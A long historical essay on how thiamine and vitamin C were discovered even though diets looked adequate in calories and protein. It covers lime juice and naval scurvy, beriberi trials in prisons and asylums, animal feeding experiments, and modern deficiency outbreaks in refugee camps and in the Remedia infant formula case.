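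Limes looked like a safe choice because botanists of the day classed them and lemons as varieties of one species. Limes were also more acidic, and many people thought the acid was what worked against scurvy. Lomax (1986), in *Difficulties in Diagnosing Infantile Scurvy Before 1878*, reports that some physicians thought the pure acid, which kept better than juice, could replace juice altogether. Lind's results with patients given vinegar and vitriol were evidence against this, but few people seem to have been reading him. The James Lind Library's *The strange disappearances of James Lind* finds an apparent gap in references to his work from 1792 to 1890.

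In 1918, Chick and colleagues showed with animals that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. The navy's lime juice was weaker still because it stood in open settling tanks and then ran through copper pipes. Air breaks down vitamin C, and copper speeds up the reaction. The juice that reached sailors could be as sour as ever and have no effect on scurvy.

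Steamships hid the problem because they usually reached port, with its fresh food, long before a healthy sailor could develop scurvy. Crews could drink useless juice every day and stay well, and officers who saw no scurvy had no reason to doubt the juice. In 1867 Parliament tightened the law that required merchant ships to carry it, because owners had been issuing adulterated juice or none. By then an owner could obey the law in full and still leave his crew unprotected.

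The navy knew the disease, knew what prevented it and had the hospital records to prove it. It then replaced lemon juice with lime juice, which it trusted because of its name and acidity. Calories did not cause this mistake, since nobody in the Admiralty defended lime juice with figures for energy or protein. A repeat of Lind's trial, with lemon juice for some patients and lime juice for others, would probably have exposed the difference in weeks, without anyone having to discover a new nutrient. There were enough patients for a trial, as the seamen's hospital at Greenwich treated more than 1,000 cases of scurvy during the 1850s.

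### The Nares expedition and the tainted-meat theory

In 1875 George Nares took two naval ships, the Alert and the Discovery, up the coast of Greenland to try to reach the North Pole. Their crews spent the winter in the ice, far longer than a steam passage between ports, with lime juice to prevent scurvy. When a party set out over the ice with sledges, two men showed signs of scurvy within days, and half the party was ill within five weeks. Some of the men who stayed on board and took lime juice daily also got scurvy.

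Chick and colleagues later compared this with the voyage of the Investigator, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice. Its crew stayed almost free of scurvy through two years of hardship. The expeditions were a generation apart and differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the juice, but it agrees with the animal experiments. Nobody in Britain drew this conclusion at the time. Most people believed that "lime juice" had protected the navy since Nelson's day, so when it failed, they began to doubt citrus fruit in general.

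In the 1890s, an expedition to Franz Josef Land, in the Russian Arctic, added to the doubts. Its doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, saw that the men who ate fresh polar bear stayed well. The ship's crew disliked bear and lived on salted and preserved meat, some of which smelled off. They got scurvy and two died, even though Koettlitz had watched each man swallow his lime juice. The Norwegian explorers Nansen and Johansen wintered in the same islands on meat and bacon and came home healthy.

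Koettlitz concluded that scurvy was slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria were thought to produce in decaying meat. He thought it was a delusion that fruit and vegetables prevented the disease. His conclusions were reasonable given what he had seen. Bacteria were as plausible a cause of scurvy as they had seemed of beriberi, and a shortage of vegetables could not easily explain why some men who ate none stayed healthy. The now accepted explanation is that fresh meat contains vitamin C, which is destroyed when the meat is preserved, but nobody at the time could measure the vitamin.

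Frederick Jackson, who had led the expedition, tested the theory with the physician Vaughan Harley by feeding tainted tinned meat to monkeys. Their paper reached the Royal Society in 1900 and blamed scurvy on "the eating of tainted food". The New York paediatrician Hess objected in his 1920 survey, *Scurvy, Past and Present*, that they never examined the monkeys' bones, where scurvy leaves its clearest marks. The animals also had bloody diarrhoea, which suggests some other illness.

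Robert Scott unintentionally ran a better test of the theory on his first Antarctic expedition, by feeding his crew preserved meat that had not spoiled. The medical staff, with Koettlitz as senior doctor, watched every tin being opened and threw out any that looked doubtful. A sledging party still came back with scurvy after three weeks, and many of the men on the ship had early signs of it. Scott decided that traces of poison too faint to see or smell must cause the disease, which made the theory almost impossible to refute by inspecting food. He switched the crew to fresh seal, Koettlitz grew watercress under a skylight, and the men recovered.

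The theory did the most harm on the sledge journeys. Scott no longer trusted dried meat, so he took seal meat that had been boiled repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed its vitamin C. In the southern summer of 1902–03 he went south on these rations with Edward Wilson and Ernest Shackleton. All three developed scurvy, and Shackleton could not pull a sledge for much of the way back. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, finds that most doctors did not accept the vitamin explanation until about 1920.

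### Scurvy in well-fed babies

Babies were also getting scurvy in the same decades, and their case most closely matches the story of the calorie. At the Hospital for Sick Children in London, Walter Cheadle described three young patients in 1878, and Thomas Barlow published the standard account in 1883. Doctors had often called the condition acute rickets, after the bone disease that many of the same children had. They missed scurvy partly because babies without teeth may not have bleeding gums. A sick baby lay with its legs completely still and screamed when anyone touched them. Barlow found in post-mortem examinations that the pain came from blood that had collected under the membrane covering the bones.

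By 1894 Barlow had seen 33 typical cases, and Lomax reports that 27 came from prosperous homes. Poor mothers usually breastfed for longer, often well past a year, and gave their children potato mashed with gravy, which supplied vitamin C. Richer families could afford the new branded powders of flour, malt or dried milk, which manufacturers promoted as equal to breast milk. Barlow blamed these foods and also, in a lecture summarised in *Progress in Medicine* (1895), condensed, sterilised and heavily diluted milk. He recommended "living food".

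Doctors who treated the poor hardly ever saw the disease, which suggests that this pattern did not arise simply because private doctors saw more rich children than poor ones. A New York physician named Winters told colleagues in 1898 that he had seen two or three dozen cases, only one of them at the free dispensary where he treated thousands of children a year. *A Case of Infantile Scurvy* (Rogers, 1903) describes a nine-month-old who had lived since birth on sterilised milk and a well-known proprietary food, the only case Rogers had met in his time at Bristol's children's hospital.

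Parents had good reason to heat milk, because raw milk carried bacteria that killed many infants. Rajakumar (2001), in *Infantile Scurvy*, links heated milk to a noticeable fall in infant deaths. Babies fed heated milk could also look well nourished. Hess prints the weight chart of one who developed scurvy while gaining weight normally, and he complained that doctors had concentrated "too sharply and too narrowly on the caloric value of foodstuffs". Weight gain did not reveal the deficiency, because a baby can grow for months on energy and protein while its vitamin C runs down. Neither the scales nor a calorie count measured vitamin C. The comparison with a total score is inexact, because calories were only one of the measures that made such food seem adequate. When American specialists debated heated milk in 1898, they argued mostly about germs and digestion.

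### The inquiry of 1898

That debate followed the first large study of the disease. The American Pediatric Society wrote to medical journals, colleges and individual doctors across North America and collected 379 cases from 138 observers. The doctors described the children's living conditions as good in 303 cases and bad in only 40, so dirt and poverty could not be the main cause. They named the food in 356 cases. Of these children, 214, or 60 per cent, had been eating proprietary foods, and 107 had been drinking sterilised milk, some along with a proprietary food. Only five had been drinking milk the doctors described as raw, but ten had been fed only breast milk.

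These figures cannot show how dangerous each food was, because nobody had counted the healthy babies who ate the same things. A popular food would appear often even if it were harmless. The evidence from treatment is stronger. No child recovered on drugs alone. Among children whose diet was changed, 257 recovered with fruit juice and 58 without it. Another eleven kept to the same diet and recovered once they had fruit juice, beef juice or both. Many children improved so quickly that it astonished the committee.

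Three of the committee's members signed a cautious report. They said that scurvy followed long use of a diet that did not suit the particular child, that proprietary foods were the main suspects, and that the risk seemed to rise the further a food was from a child's natural one. One doctor at the meeting still wanted every conclusion struck out. Another, Buckingham, said he believed both that sterilised milk caused scurvy and that collective inquiries were an unreliable way to get information.

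Another member of the committee, Augustus Caillé, wrote a minority report calling scurvy a chronic ptomaine poisoning, much as Koettlitz did. He held that sterilising or cooking milk was not in itself to blame, but he recommended the same treatment as his colleagues, fruit juice and a change of food. As with Takaki's protein theory, the remedy worked even though the explanation was wrong. The disagreement still mattered for prevention, because a parent who believed Caillé would look for cleaner milk and keep heating it.

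Hess later found good evidence against poison in the milk. Among babies who drank pasteurised milk from the same supply, those who got it undiluted were the least likely to develop scurvy. If the milk had contained a poison, they should have been the most likely, since they drank the most milk. He also reported that babies who had flour added to their milk got scurvy no more readily than those who drank it plain, so starch does not seem to raise the need for vitamin C as it does for thiamine.

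Doctors were still making the same mistake in New York shortly before the First World War. The city's milk commission said that milk heated to 145 degrees Fahrenheit kept its chemical constituents. Relying on this, the Hebrew Asylum, an orphanage, stopped giving its babies orange juice, and several developed scurvy. Rajakumar describes how Hess, the doctor there, cured them with raw milk, orange juice or potatoes.

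## How were thiamine and vitamin C found when energy and protein looked sufficient?

Investigators found thiamine and vitamin C by starting with beriberi and scurvy and working back to the food. They compared people who ate different kinds of rice, found animals that developed similar illnesses, gave animals diets that differed in one ingredient, and tested extracts until they had pure crystals. The work lasted from the 1890s until 1932. For most of that time, they knew which foods prevented each disease but not which substance in those foods was responsible.

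### Comparing people who ate different rice

Adolphe Vorderman, a Dutch medical inspector in Java, ran the first large comparison. In 1895 his colleague Christiaan Eijkman told him that laboratory chickens fell ill on polished rice and recovered on unpolished rice. Vorderman recalled never seeing beriberi in prisons that served unpolished rice, but he did not want to rely on his memory. According to the James Lind Library, he wrote to the heads of local governments to ask what their prisoners mainly ate and whether they got beriberi, without mentioning any connection between the two.

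The answers fitted his impression, so he visited the prisons himself. Officially he was inspecting the prisoners' health. He kept the food sampling secret in case suppliers swapped their usual rice for another kind, and he made no comment even when the rice was bad. He posted sealed samples to the capital, Batavia, where experts classified them from bottles marked only with a letter or number. Many samples were mixtures, so he added finer categories. He showed his colleagues the beriberi figures only after every prison had its category, so they could not have put a doubtful sample in the category that suited the theory.

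The survey covered 101 prisons and almost 300,000 prisoners, according to Eijkman's 1929 Nobel lecture, *Antineuritic Vitamin and Beriberi*. Carpenter's *The Nobel Prize and the discovery of vitamins* reports that fewer than one prisoner in 10,000 had beriberi where the rice was mostly unpolished, compared with one in 39 where it was mostly white. Differences in hygiene did not match this pattern. Some prisoners faked the disease because an advanced case could get them released, but that would not explain why beriberi was so rare where the rice was mostly unpolished.

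The prisons Vorderman compared chose their rice by local custom, so those serving white rice were in different districts and may have differed in other ways. His critics suggested that an infection was attacking prisoners weakened by poor food. But an overlooked factor could hardly explain a roughly 300-fold difference, because it would have to raise the risk at least that much and coincide almost perfectly with the use of white rice.

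But people who believed beriberi was an infection could reinterpret even good evidence about food. In 1902 a doctor named Hulshoff-Pol reported a trial among mental patients in the Dutch East Indies. None of those who received mung beans had beriberi, but 42 per cent of those in pavilions with disinfected rice did. He concluded that the beans had improved the patients' nutrition and so helped them resist infection.

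William Fletcher, the district surgeon in Kuala Lumpur, expected to refute the theory that rice caused beriberi. In 1905 the disease had struck 94 of the 219 patients treated in the town's lunatic asylum and killed 27. On 5 December 1905 he lined up the 59 patients present and numbered them off (Fletcher, 1907). The odd numbers kept eating white rice from Siam, while the even numbers got Indian rice, which millers boil before they remove the husk. Boiling carries much of the thiamine into the grain, where milling cannot remove it. New patients joined the two groups alternately. Everyone had the same meat, fish and vegetables from the same kitchen, but each kind of rice had its own pots, spoons and plates to rule out contamination.

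By the end of 1906, 34 of the 120 patients on white rice had suffered from beriberi and 18 had died. Only two of the 123 patients on Indian rice had beriberi, and both had it when they arrived. If the rice had made no difference and each patient had fallen ill independently of the others, the chance of a difference this large would have been less than one in a billion.

An infection would break the assumption of independence, because one sick patient could infect a whole ward. Fletcher dealt with this in June by making the two groups exchange wards. No one on Indian rice fell ill, even in the ward where beriberi had been common. The groups also mixed in the courtyard by day. He moved ten sick patients onto Indian rice, and all of them recovered without anyone in their new group catching the disease. To make room for them, he moved the first four apparently healthy men on the list onto white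 rice. Two of them developed beriberi and one died.

Fletcher kept patients on white rice into 1907, well after the pattern was clear, and another twelve cases followed. *Of Rice and Men*, a set of teaching notes from the SHiPS Resource Center, describes a trial by Fraser and Stanton that raises the same ethical problem. They took healthy labourers to an isolated area of forest and gave half white rice and the other half a fuller diet. When the men on white rice fell ill, they switched the two groups' diets. The first group recovered and the second got beriberi. This was strong evidence that the diet was responsible, but it meant giving men a ration that had just made their fellow workers ill.

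These comparisons could not show what was wrong with white rice. Fletcher left three explanations open: a poison in the rice, a shortage of protein, or poor nourishment that made patients vulnerable to a germ. There was already evidence against a protein shortage. *Notes on beriberi in the Malay Peninsula and on Christmas Island* reports that beriberi could spread among long-term prisoners in the Malay States whose diet met the accepted standard for protein. But governments could act without knowing the cause. In 1910 the Far Eastern Association of Tropical Medicine resolved that beriberi was associated with white rice as a staple food and asked governments to take notice.

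### Animals that fell ill in the same way

Eijkman joined a Dutch commission in 1886 to look for the cause of beriberi. The commission thought it had probably found a germ and went home, leaving him in Java to continue the work. Disinfection worked less well than he had hoped. Then the laboratory's chickens began to stagger, fall over and die of a spreading paralysis. Under the microscope he found nerve damage like that in beriberi patients. He suspected an infection, but even the birds he kept apart fell ill. The outbreak stopped after some months, before he could explain it.

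The birds' food explained the disease. To save money, the laboratory keeper had been feeding them cooked polished rice from the military hospital, until a new cook refused to supply military rice for civilian chickens. The birds had eaten polished rice from 17 June to 27 November, and the disease had broken out on 10 July and cleared up in the last days of November.

Eijkman then produced the disease deliberately. Chickens on polished rice usually fell ill after three or four weeks, while those on unpolished rice stayed healthy. Spoilage could not be the reason, because unpolished rice goes mouldy more easily yet did no harm. Rice bran, the part that polishing removes, protected the birds.

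Starvation was harder to rule out because the sick birds lost a lot of weight. When Eijkman added meat to a starchy diet, the birds stopped wasting away but still developed the nerve disease, though it took longer. Years later, in Holland, he gave eight chickens water and no solid food, and six developed the disease. He then gave sick, starving birds eight to ten grams of yeast a day, and they recovered while still losing weight. Since birds could develop the disease without wasting and recover from it while starving, a shortage of energy could not be the main cause.

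Even so, Eijkman wrongly proposed that a starchy diet produced a poison and that the bran contained an antidote. This fitted his results, because sago and tapioca, also nearly pure starch, made chickens ill too. Curing more birds with bran could not show whether he was right, since bran would work whether it contained an antidote or a nutrient.

Gerrit Grijns, who took over the research in 1896, fed chickens a diet without starch, consisting only of meat heated under pressure. They developed the same disease, and either bran or beans prevented it. Grijns concluded that natural foods contain substances the nerves need, and that these substances break down easily. The biographical entry *Eijkman, Christiaan* dates this proposal to 1901 and notes that Eijkman still believed a poison was responsible for some years afterwards. Grijns had published in Dutch, and World Neurology's *Gerrit Grijns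 in Java* reports that his work was widely recognised only after an English translation appeared in 1935.

Many doctors doubted that the chickens had beriberi. Eijkman could produce the disease in pigeons and rice birds but hardly ever in mammals. Studying more chickens would not have answered this objection. The evidence from prisons and asylums helped, because changing the rice had the same effect on people.

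In Norway, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich tried to produce beriberi in a mammal. *Impact of vitamin research upon medical practice* (1953) describes how they fed guinea pigs oats and bran and recognised almost at once that the animals had scurvy. The missing substance occurred in different foods from the one that prevented beriberi and was much more perishable. Holst and Frølich published in 1907, and researchers could then test remedies for scurvy in guinea pigs instead of waiting for human cases.

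Holst and Frølich were lucky in their choice of animal. Hemilä lists the guinea pig, the primates and fruit-eating bats as the few mammals that cannot make vitamin C. Rats or dogs would not have developed scurvy on the same grain, because they make their own vitamin C. English researchers cited Holst and Frølich's work in 1912 and were testing citrus juice on guinea pigs by 1918, so Gutiontov (2014) overstates the neglect in writing that scientists ignored the findings for decades.

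McCollum, a leading nutrition researcher, rejected the guinea pig as evidence for a scurvy vitamin. In *The Supplementary Dietary Relationships Among Our Natural Foodstuffs* (1917), he reasoned that a diet with 10 per cent milk supplied every unidentified nutrient that rats and pigs needed, and probably enough for other mammals. Guinea pigs fed oats and plenty of milk still got scurvy, so he blamed constipation. He reported curing crippled animals with liquid paraffin, which contains no vitamin. He was wrong to generalise from rats, which need no vitamin C in their food. The treated guinea pigs may have recovered because they drank more milk, which contains a little of the vitamin.

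### Equal energy and protein from different foods

Polished and unpolished rice differ in protein, fat and minerals as well as thiamine. To test whether the accepted measures were sufficient, researchers had to match diets on those measures and see whether the animals still differed.

At the University of Wisconsin, Edwin Hart and his colleagues did this with cattle in the single-grain experiment of 1907–11, which grew out of Babcock's trial with two heifers. Each ration came from a single plant. *The Birth of Vitamin A*, in *On Wisconsin*, reports that cows on the maize ration were healthy, while cows on the wheat ration were stunted and blind and bore dead calves. *Edwin Bret Hart*, a memoir by one of Hart's students (Elvehjem, 1954), credits the resulting bulletin with laying the foundation for most modern nutrition research.

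Killion (2022), in *The Agricultural Chemist at the Table*, finds that many chemists at American agricultural colleges, like Babcock, doubted that numbers alone could measure a food's value. In 1899 Myer Jaffa of the University of California warned an audience of farmers against eating entirely by dietary tables. The cattle experiment provided visible evidence for these doubts.

McCollum, who joined the Wisconsin group, later attributed much of the difference to the leaves in the maize feed, which the wheat feed lacked. Green leaves supply what he came to call vitamin A. Adding certain mineral salts to the wheat ration also greatly improved the cows' chances of bearing healthy calves. The experiment could not have revealed a shortage of thiamine or vitamin C, because cattle make their own vitamin C and bacteria in their stomachs make thiamine. It could show that energy and protein were not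 enough, but not which of the many other differences between wheat and maize was responsible.

A purified diet limits what can differ between two groups of animals. At Cambridge, the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins made one from casein (the main protein in milk), starch, cane sugar, lard and mineral salts, and measured its energy in a bomb calorimeter at 4.98 calories a gram. *Feeding Experiments Illustrating the Importance of Accessory Factors in Normal Dietaries* (1912) describes how he fed this diet to two matched groups of young rats and gave one group a little milk as well. The milk was usually two or three cubic centimetres a day, around half a teaspoon, and its solids were about 4 per cent or less of the food eaten. The rats that got milk drank it before both groups were given the same food, so it could not make the main diet taste better.

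The best-known trial used sixteen male rats that weighed about 44.5 grams on average. After 18 days, the eight given milk averaged 74.6 grams and the eight without it averaged 48.1. Hopkins then switched the milk to the second group. After another 32 days, the first group's average had fallen to 72.2 grams and the second group's had risen to 76.2. The reversal made it very unlikely that the first group had initially grown faster only because its rats were stronger.

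He did not measure how much food the rats ate in that trial, but he did in his others, and the rats without milk ate less in total. In the first experiment, six of them took in 1,741 calories over 13 days, while the six with milk took in 2,440. But the rats with milk were soon much larger, and larger animals eat more. A fairer test is to compare calories per 100 grams of body weight in the first nine or ten days, before the groups differed much in size.

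Hopkins also measured how much extra growth a little more food could produce. He gave other rats fixed amounts of a complete diet, which included more milk. Those on 45 calories a day per 100 grams of body weight gained 19.4 per cent by the ninth day, and those on 60 calories gained 29.7 per cent. Each extra calorie therefore went with

(29.7 − 19.4) ÷ (60 − 45) = about 0.69 percentage points of extra growth

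The table applies this rate to three of his main experiments. The last two columns show how much extra growth the additional food should have produced and how much the rats given milk achieved.

| Experiment | Daily calories per 100 g, without milk | Daily calories per 100 g, with milk | Weight gain without milk (per cent) | Weight gain with milk (per cent) | Extra gain expected from the extra food (points) | Extra gain observed (points) |
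|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 54.9 | 59.4 | 25.2 | 54.5 | 3.1 | 29.3 |
| III | 61.2 | 62.5 | 12.8 | 35.1 | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| V | 48.5 | 50.5 | 23.5 | 46.3 | 1.4 | 22.8 |

Eating more explains about a tenth of the difference in the first experiment and even less in the other two. The rate used for this estimate is rough, because rats on the same fixed ration varied widely and grew less than the rats given milk in Hopkins's main experiments, for a reason he could not find. But the true rate would have to be more than nine times as high for food intake to explain these results.

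The timing also counts against loss of appetite as the cause of the weight loss. In the third experiment, the rats without milk began to lose weight on the ninth day, when they were still eating over 60 calories and 2.6 grams of protein per 100 grams of body weight, and their appetite fell only later. Milk also made little difference to how well the rats absorbed their food. In the first experiment, those without it absorbed 91.3 per cent of the energy and those with it absorbed 91.6 per cent. A researcher who measured only absorption, as Mori had with his soldiers, would have rated the two diets as equal.

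Later researchers used a stricter control called pair-feeding. They matched each animal on a deficient diet with a partner of the same sex, age and weight on a complete diet. Each day they weighed what the deficient animal ate, and they gave its partner the same amount the next day. If the partner also stopped growing, a shortage of food might explain the result. If it kept growing on the same energy and protein, something else had to be missing from the deficient diet.

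Pair-feeding has two drawbacks. The partner is hungry, so it tends to eat its ration at once and fast for the rest of the day, which can itself affect its growth. A lack of thiamine also reduces appetite, so matching the two animals' food leaves part of the deficiency's harm out of the comparison. Researchers therefore often add a third group that eats the complete diet freely. The difference between this group and the pair-fed partners shows the effect of eating less, and the difference between the partners and the deficient animals shows the effect of the missing nutrient itself.

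Carpenter notes that other researchers could not reproduce Hopkins's result with so little milk. Traces of vitamins in the basic diet could have affected such experiments. Hopkins found that rats kept growing slowly without milk when he used ordinary commercial casein, and stopped only when he purified the ingredients thoroughly. In Wisconsin, McCollum's purified diet included lactose, a sugar made from milk. According to Elvehjem, Hart thought lactose too expensive and suggested a cheaper sugar. The rats then lacked B vitamins as well as vitamin A, because the lactose had been supplying the B vitamins unnoticed. The exact dose of milk in Hopkins's trials is therefore doubtful, but other laboratories confirmed that rats need more than pure protein, fat, carbohydrate and salts.

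### From an extract to a crystal

To identify the missing substance, researchers needed an assay, a test for how much of it a sample contained. Nobody knew its chemistry, so they used sick animals as the test. A chemist would separate rice bran into fractions and feed each one to birds living on polished rice. Whichever fraction kept the birds healthy contained the substance, and the chemist would divide that fraction again.

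In 1911, Chamberlain and Vedder used this method in the Philippines to test the theory that white rice lacked phosphorus. *Medical Opinion and Movement* (1912) reports that phosphates, phosphoric acid and several other salts failed to protect their chickens, though the numbers were small. An extract of the bran in cold water and alcohol did protect them. Casimir Funk, a Polish biochemist in London, boiled yeast in sulphuric acid for a day, which would have destroyed any complex phosphorus compound. The yeast still cured birds.

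Funk reported in 1911 that he had isolated the substance that prevented beriberi. He was wrong, but in 1912 he made a more lasting contribution by grouping beriberi, scurvy and pellagra together as deficiency diseases. Pellagra, which causes skin sores and dementia, was common among poor people who lived on maize. Funk guessed that each disease came from lacking a different "vitamine", a vital substance from the chemical class of amines. Most vitamins turned out not to be amines, so scientists dropped the final "e" in 1920.

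An assay could also compare foods before anyone had isolated a vitamin. To compare how well two juices prevent scurvy, a researcher gives guinea pigs a diet that causes it, adds different daily doses of each juice, and finds the smallest dose of each that protects them. Chick and her colleagues compared limes with lemons this way in 1918 and found that an animal needed about four times as much lime juice as lemon juice for the same protection. The Admiralty had no such test when it chose limes. But each animal assay took weeks, and it measured a juice's strength without identifying the substance responsible.

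In 1926 two Dutch chemists in Java, Barend Jansen and Willem Donath, obtained pure crystals of thiamine from rice bran. Until then, sceptics could object that no one had ever seen a vitamin. Jansen and Donath found that two milligrams in a kilogram of polished rice protected birds from the nerve disease. They sent about 40 milligrams to Eijkman, who confirmed that it prevented and cured the illness in pigeons and young cocks. Extrapolating from the birds, he estimated that a person needed one or two milligrams a day.

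Vitamin C took longer to identify, partly because the chemist who isolated it was looking for something else. Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian working in Hopkins's laboratory, was studying how cells use oxygen. In 1928 he isolated a substance from adrenal glands, using a quick chemical test to track it. He knew little about the substance, and the journal's editor settled on the name hexuronic acid.

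Meanwhile, other groups were trying to extract the vitamin from lemon juice, and had to wait for guinea pig results at every step. In 1932 Charles Glen King of the University of Pittsburgh reported that he had extracted it and that his crystals matched hexuronic acid. Szent-Györgyi soon confirmed that his own crystals cured scurvy in guinea pigs. He had obtained vitamin C four years earlier without knowing it, because his test detected the molecule but didn't show its effect in the body.

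### Why a finer calorie count would not have helped

The soldiers who ate white rice in Mori's trial absorbed about 2,581 calories a day and needed about a milligram of thiamine. Even if thiamine released as much heat as fat, 9 calories a gram, that milligram would have added only 0.009 calories, about one part in 287,000 of the day's total. No calorimeter of the time could have detected a difference that small in a day's food.

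Even a perfect calorimeter would not have found thiamine, because it measures only heat, and about two milligrams of extra starch would have released the same 0.009 calories. The body uses thiamine to release energy from carbohydrate, not as fuel. More precise nitrogen measurements would not have identified either vitamin, since vitamin C contains no nitrogen and a milligram of thiamine contains about as much as a milligram of ordinary protein.

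## Did measuring nutrients separately end the problem?

Separate standards for vitamins helped make beriberi, scurvy and pellagra rare in most countries. But all three came back where people depended on a narrow range of food and nobody checked it for the missing nutrient. Some of the separate measures also misled the people who relied on them.

In 1918 McCollum complained that people who planned diets still treated calories as "the factor of prime importance". He also no longer believed that eating a variety of foods ensured adequate nutrition. He had enjoyed a dinner of steak, bread, butter, potatoes, peas, gravy, a gelatin dessert and coffee, but judged that a laboratory animal would not stay healthy on such food for long. His own list of essential nutrients was incomplete, however, because he had rejected the idea of a vitamin that prevents scurvy.

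### Standards and enriched flour

In 1941 a committee of the US National Research Council drew up the first Recommended Dietary Allowances. It recommended 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein a day for a moderately active man, compared with Atwater's 3,400 and 125. The committee also set targets for eight vitamins and minerals, including 1.8 milligrams of thiamine and 75 milligrams of vitamin C.

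The United States began adding thiamine, riboflavin and niacin (all B vitamins) to white flour in the same year, and later to maize meal. Pellagra comes from a lack of niacin, and *Outbreak of Pellagra Among Mozambican Refugees*, from the US public health agency CDC, credits enriched flour with much of the disease's decline in America. But enrichment probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because pellagra was already becoming less common before enrichment began. *Pellagra and its prevention and control in major emergencies* (Weise Prinzo, 2000) reports that cases fell sharply between 1930 and 1933, mainly because farming and the economy improved.

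Canada provides a clearer result. In the late 1990s it required millers to add folic acid, another B vitamin, to white flour to prevent neural tube defects, which are malformations of the brain and spine. De Wals and colleagues (2007) counted these defects among 1.9 million births in seven provinces. The rate fell from 1.58 per thousand births before the change to 0.86 after it, a drop of 46 per cent. The study had no untreated group, but the rate fell as millers introduced the enriched flour, and it fell most in the provinces where it had been highest.

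### Rations in refugee camps

Refugees who depend on food aid have little choice about what they eat, like the soldiers and prisoners for whom officials wrote the first ration standards. *Meeting the challenges of micronutrient deficiencies in emergency-affected populations* (Weise Prinzo and de Benoist, 2002) reports that relief agencies tried to meet people's average energy needs but often made no provision for micronutrients, the vitamins and minerals needed in small amounts.

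The ration in the camps for Bhutanese refugees in Nepal met its energy target. Each person received 430 grams of polished rice a day, plus split beans, oil, sugar, salt and 100 grams of vegetables. By Atwater's figures, the rice alone supplied about 1,500 calories. Upadhyay's *Persistent Micronutrient Problems among Refugees in Nepal* describes the ration as adequate in calories and protein. The share of refugees who were dangerously thin for their height fell from over 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Then, in September 1993, health workers reported beriberi, and soon afterwards pellagra and scurvy.

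The agencies replaced the polished rice with parboiled rice, which keeps more of its thiamine. They also swapped radishes for leafy greens and added 40 grams a day of vitamin-fortified blended flour.

| Disease in the Nepal camps | Earlier rate (new cases per 10,000 people per day) | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beriberi | 0.55 (January 1994) | 0.03 (March 1996) |
| Scurvy | 2.53 (April 1994) | 0.22 (March 1996) |
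| Pellagra | 0.57 (March 1994) | 0 (January 1995) |

At its worst, scurvy struck more than 20 people a day in a population of roughly 90,000. The exact rates are uncertain because health workers diagnosed all three diseases from symptoms, without blood tests, and sore gums from poor hygiene can look like scurvy. The agencies also changed several foods at once and actively searched for patients, so the figures cannot show which measure helped most. Some families traded the parboiled rice for polished rice, which they found softer and gave to children and the sick.

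The published figures leave it unclear whether the ration for Mozambican refugees in Malawi met its energy target. Between February and October 1990, 17,878 of 285,942 refugees (6.3 per cent) developed pellagra. The outbreak followed months without groundnuts, the ration's best source of niacin. CDC reports that the ration without groundnuts provided 4.0 milligrams of niacin a day and less than 2.0 milligrams per 1,000 calories, which implies more than 2,000 calories a day. But the 400 grams of maize flour, 40 grams of beans and 20 grams of sugar that Weise Prinzo lists would supply only about 1,650 calories a day.

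Counting niacin was also harder than it looked. The body can use only about 30 per cent of the niacin in untreated maize, though it can make some more from tryptophan, a component of protein. The 400 grams of maize flour contained 5.6 milligrams of niacin and enough tryptophan to make another 1.3. The usable amount was therefore

(0.30 × 5.6) + 1.3 = about 3.0 milligrams

An analysis that ignored absorption would have given 6.9 milligrams of niacin, more than twice the usable amount. Even the full recommended ration, with 60 grams of groundnuts, supplied only 7.5 usable milligrams against a recommended intake of 12. Pellagra persisted after the groundnuts returned, so the agencies fortified bean meal and then most of the maize flour. The national health statistics could not have revealed pellagra before the first outbreak in 1989, because clinics had recorded it under unspecified "nutritional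 disorders".

The energy target for rations at Kakuma camp in Kenya was 2,100 calories a day, but in 2017 and 2018 refugees received food containing 900 to 1,700 calories and some electronic cash, which the agencies expected them to spend partly on fruit and vegetables. *Scurvy Outbreak Among South Sudanese Adolescents and Young Men* (Ververs, Muriithi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 45 patients with suspected scurvy, who all ate one meal a day. They were short of energy and had spent the cash on the cheapest source of it, more grain and beans. Since arriving, 43 of them had bought no fruit, vegetables or potatoes.

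The ration did include a fortified flour that supplied 36 milligrams of vitamin C a day before cooking, enough to prevent scurvy. When the World Food Programme simulated the cooking in a laboratory, less than 16 per cent of the vitamin survived, leaving under 6 milligrams. Lind's lemon concentrate had also failed because boiling destroyed the vitamin. Blood samples from three patients showed vitamin C at the low end of the normal range, so the diagnosis rested mainly on their symptoms, diet and recovery. Everyone treated with vitamin C improved within a week. Clinics had seen the first patients in August 2017 and given some of them antibiotics and painkillers, but nobody told the UN refugee agency until January.

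Scurvy was common in African camps in the 1980s too. In *Alleviation of nutritional deficiency diseases in refugees*, Berry-Koch, Moench and colleagues list estimates from Somalia that range from 5.6 to 45.2 per cent of the camp population. The rations followed the official recommendations for emergency food aid and contained almost no vitamin C. They were also poorly balanced in energy and protein, so the outbreak in Nepal is a closer parallel to the Japanese army's beriberi than these outbreaks or the one at Kakuma.

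### The formula without thiamine

In 2003 a German company, Humana, made a soy-based infant formula for the Israeli brand Remedia. *Thiamine-Deficient Infant Formula* (Shamir, 2012) reports the company's explanation that an employee had left out thiamine because soybeans contain it naturally. The employee had not allowed for the heat treatment that destroyed it.

Humana sent the new product to a laboratory for nutrient analysis. According to Israeli media reports summarised by Shamir, the laboratory should have measured thiamine but returned no result for it. Quality control did not notice the missing result, and the formula went to Israel. When another employee noticed, a superior decided there was no need to repeat the test because the shipment had already left.

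The label still listed 385 micrograms of thiamine per 100 grams, according to the indictment described in The Jerusalem Post's *Eight charged in Remedia scandal*. Just Food reported that Humana's later tests found 29 to 37 micrograms, less than a tenth of the listed amount. Israeli officials detected no thiamine, but their test could not detect less than 50 micrograms per 100 grams, so the two findings are consistent.

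Doctors identified the cause through a boy of five and a half months who came to a Tel Aviv hospital with vomiting and abnormal eye movements. They suspected a lack of thiamine and injected him with it, and he improved within hours. Fattal-Valevski, Kesler and colleagues (2005), in *Outbreak of Life-Threatening Thiamine Deficiency in Infants in Israel*, describe him and eight other patients. Most had begun with vomiting or lethargy, which have many causes, and all nine also had an infection. One girl had been admitted to hospital almost four weeks before him. Her doctors suspected a metabolic disease and added vitamins to her drip. She improved the next day but stayed on the same formula until the public warning in November.

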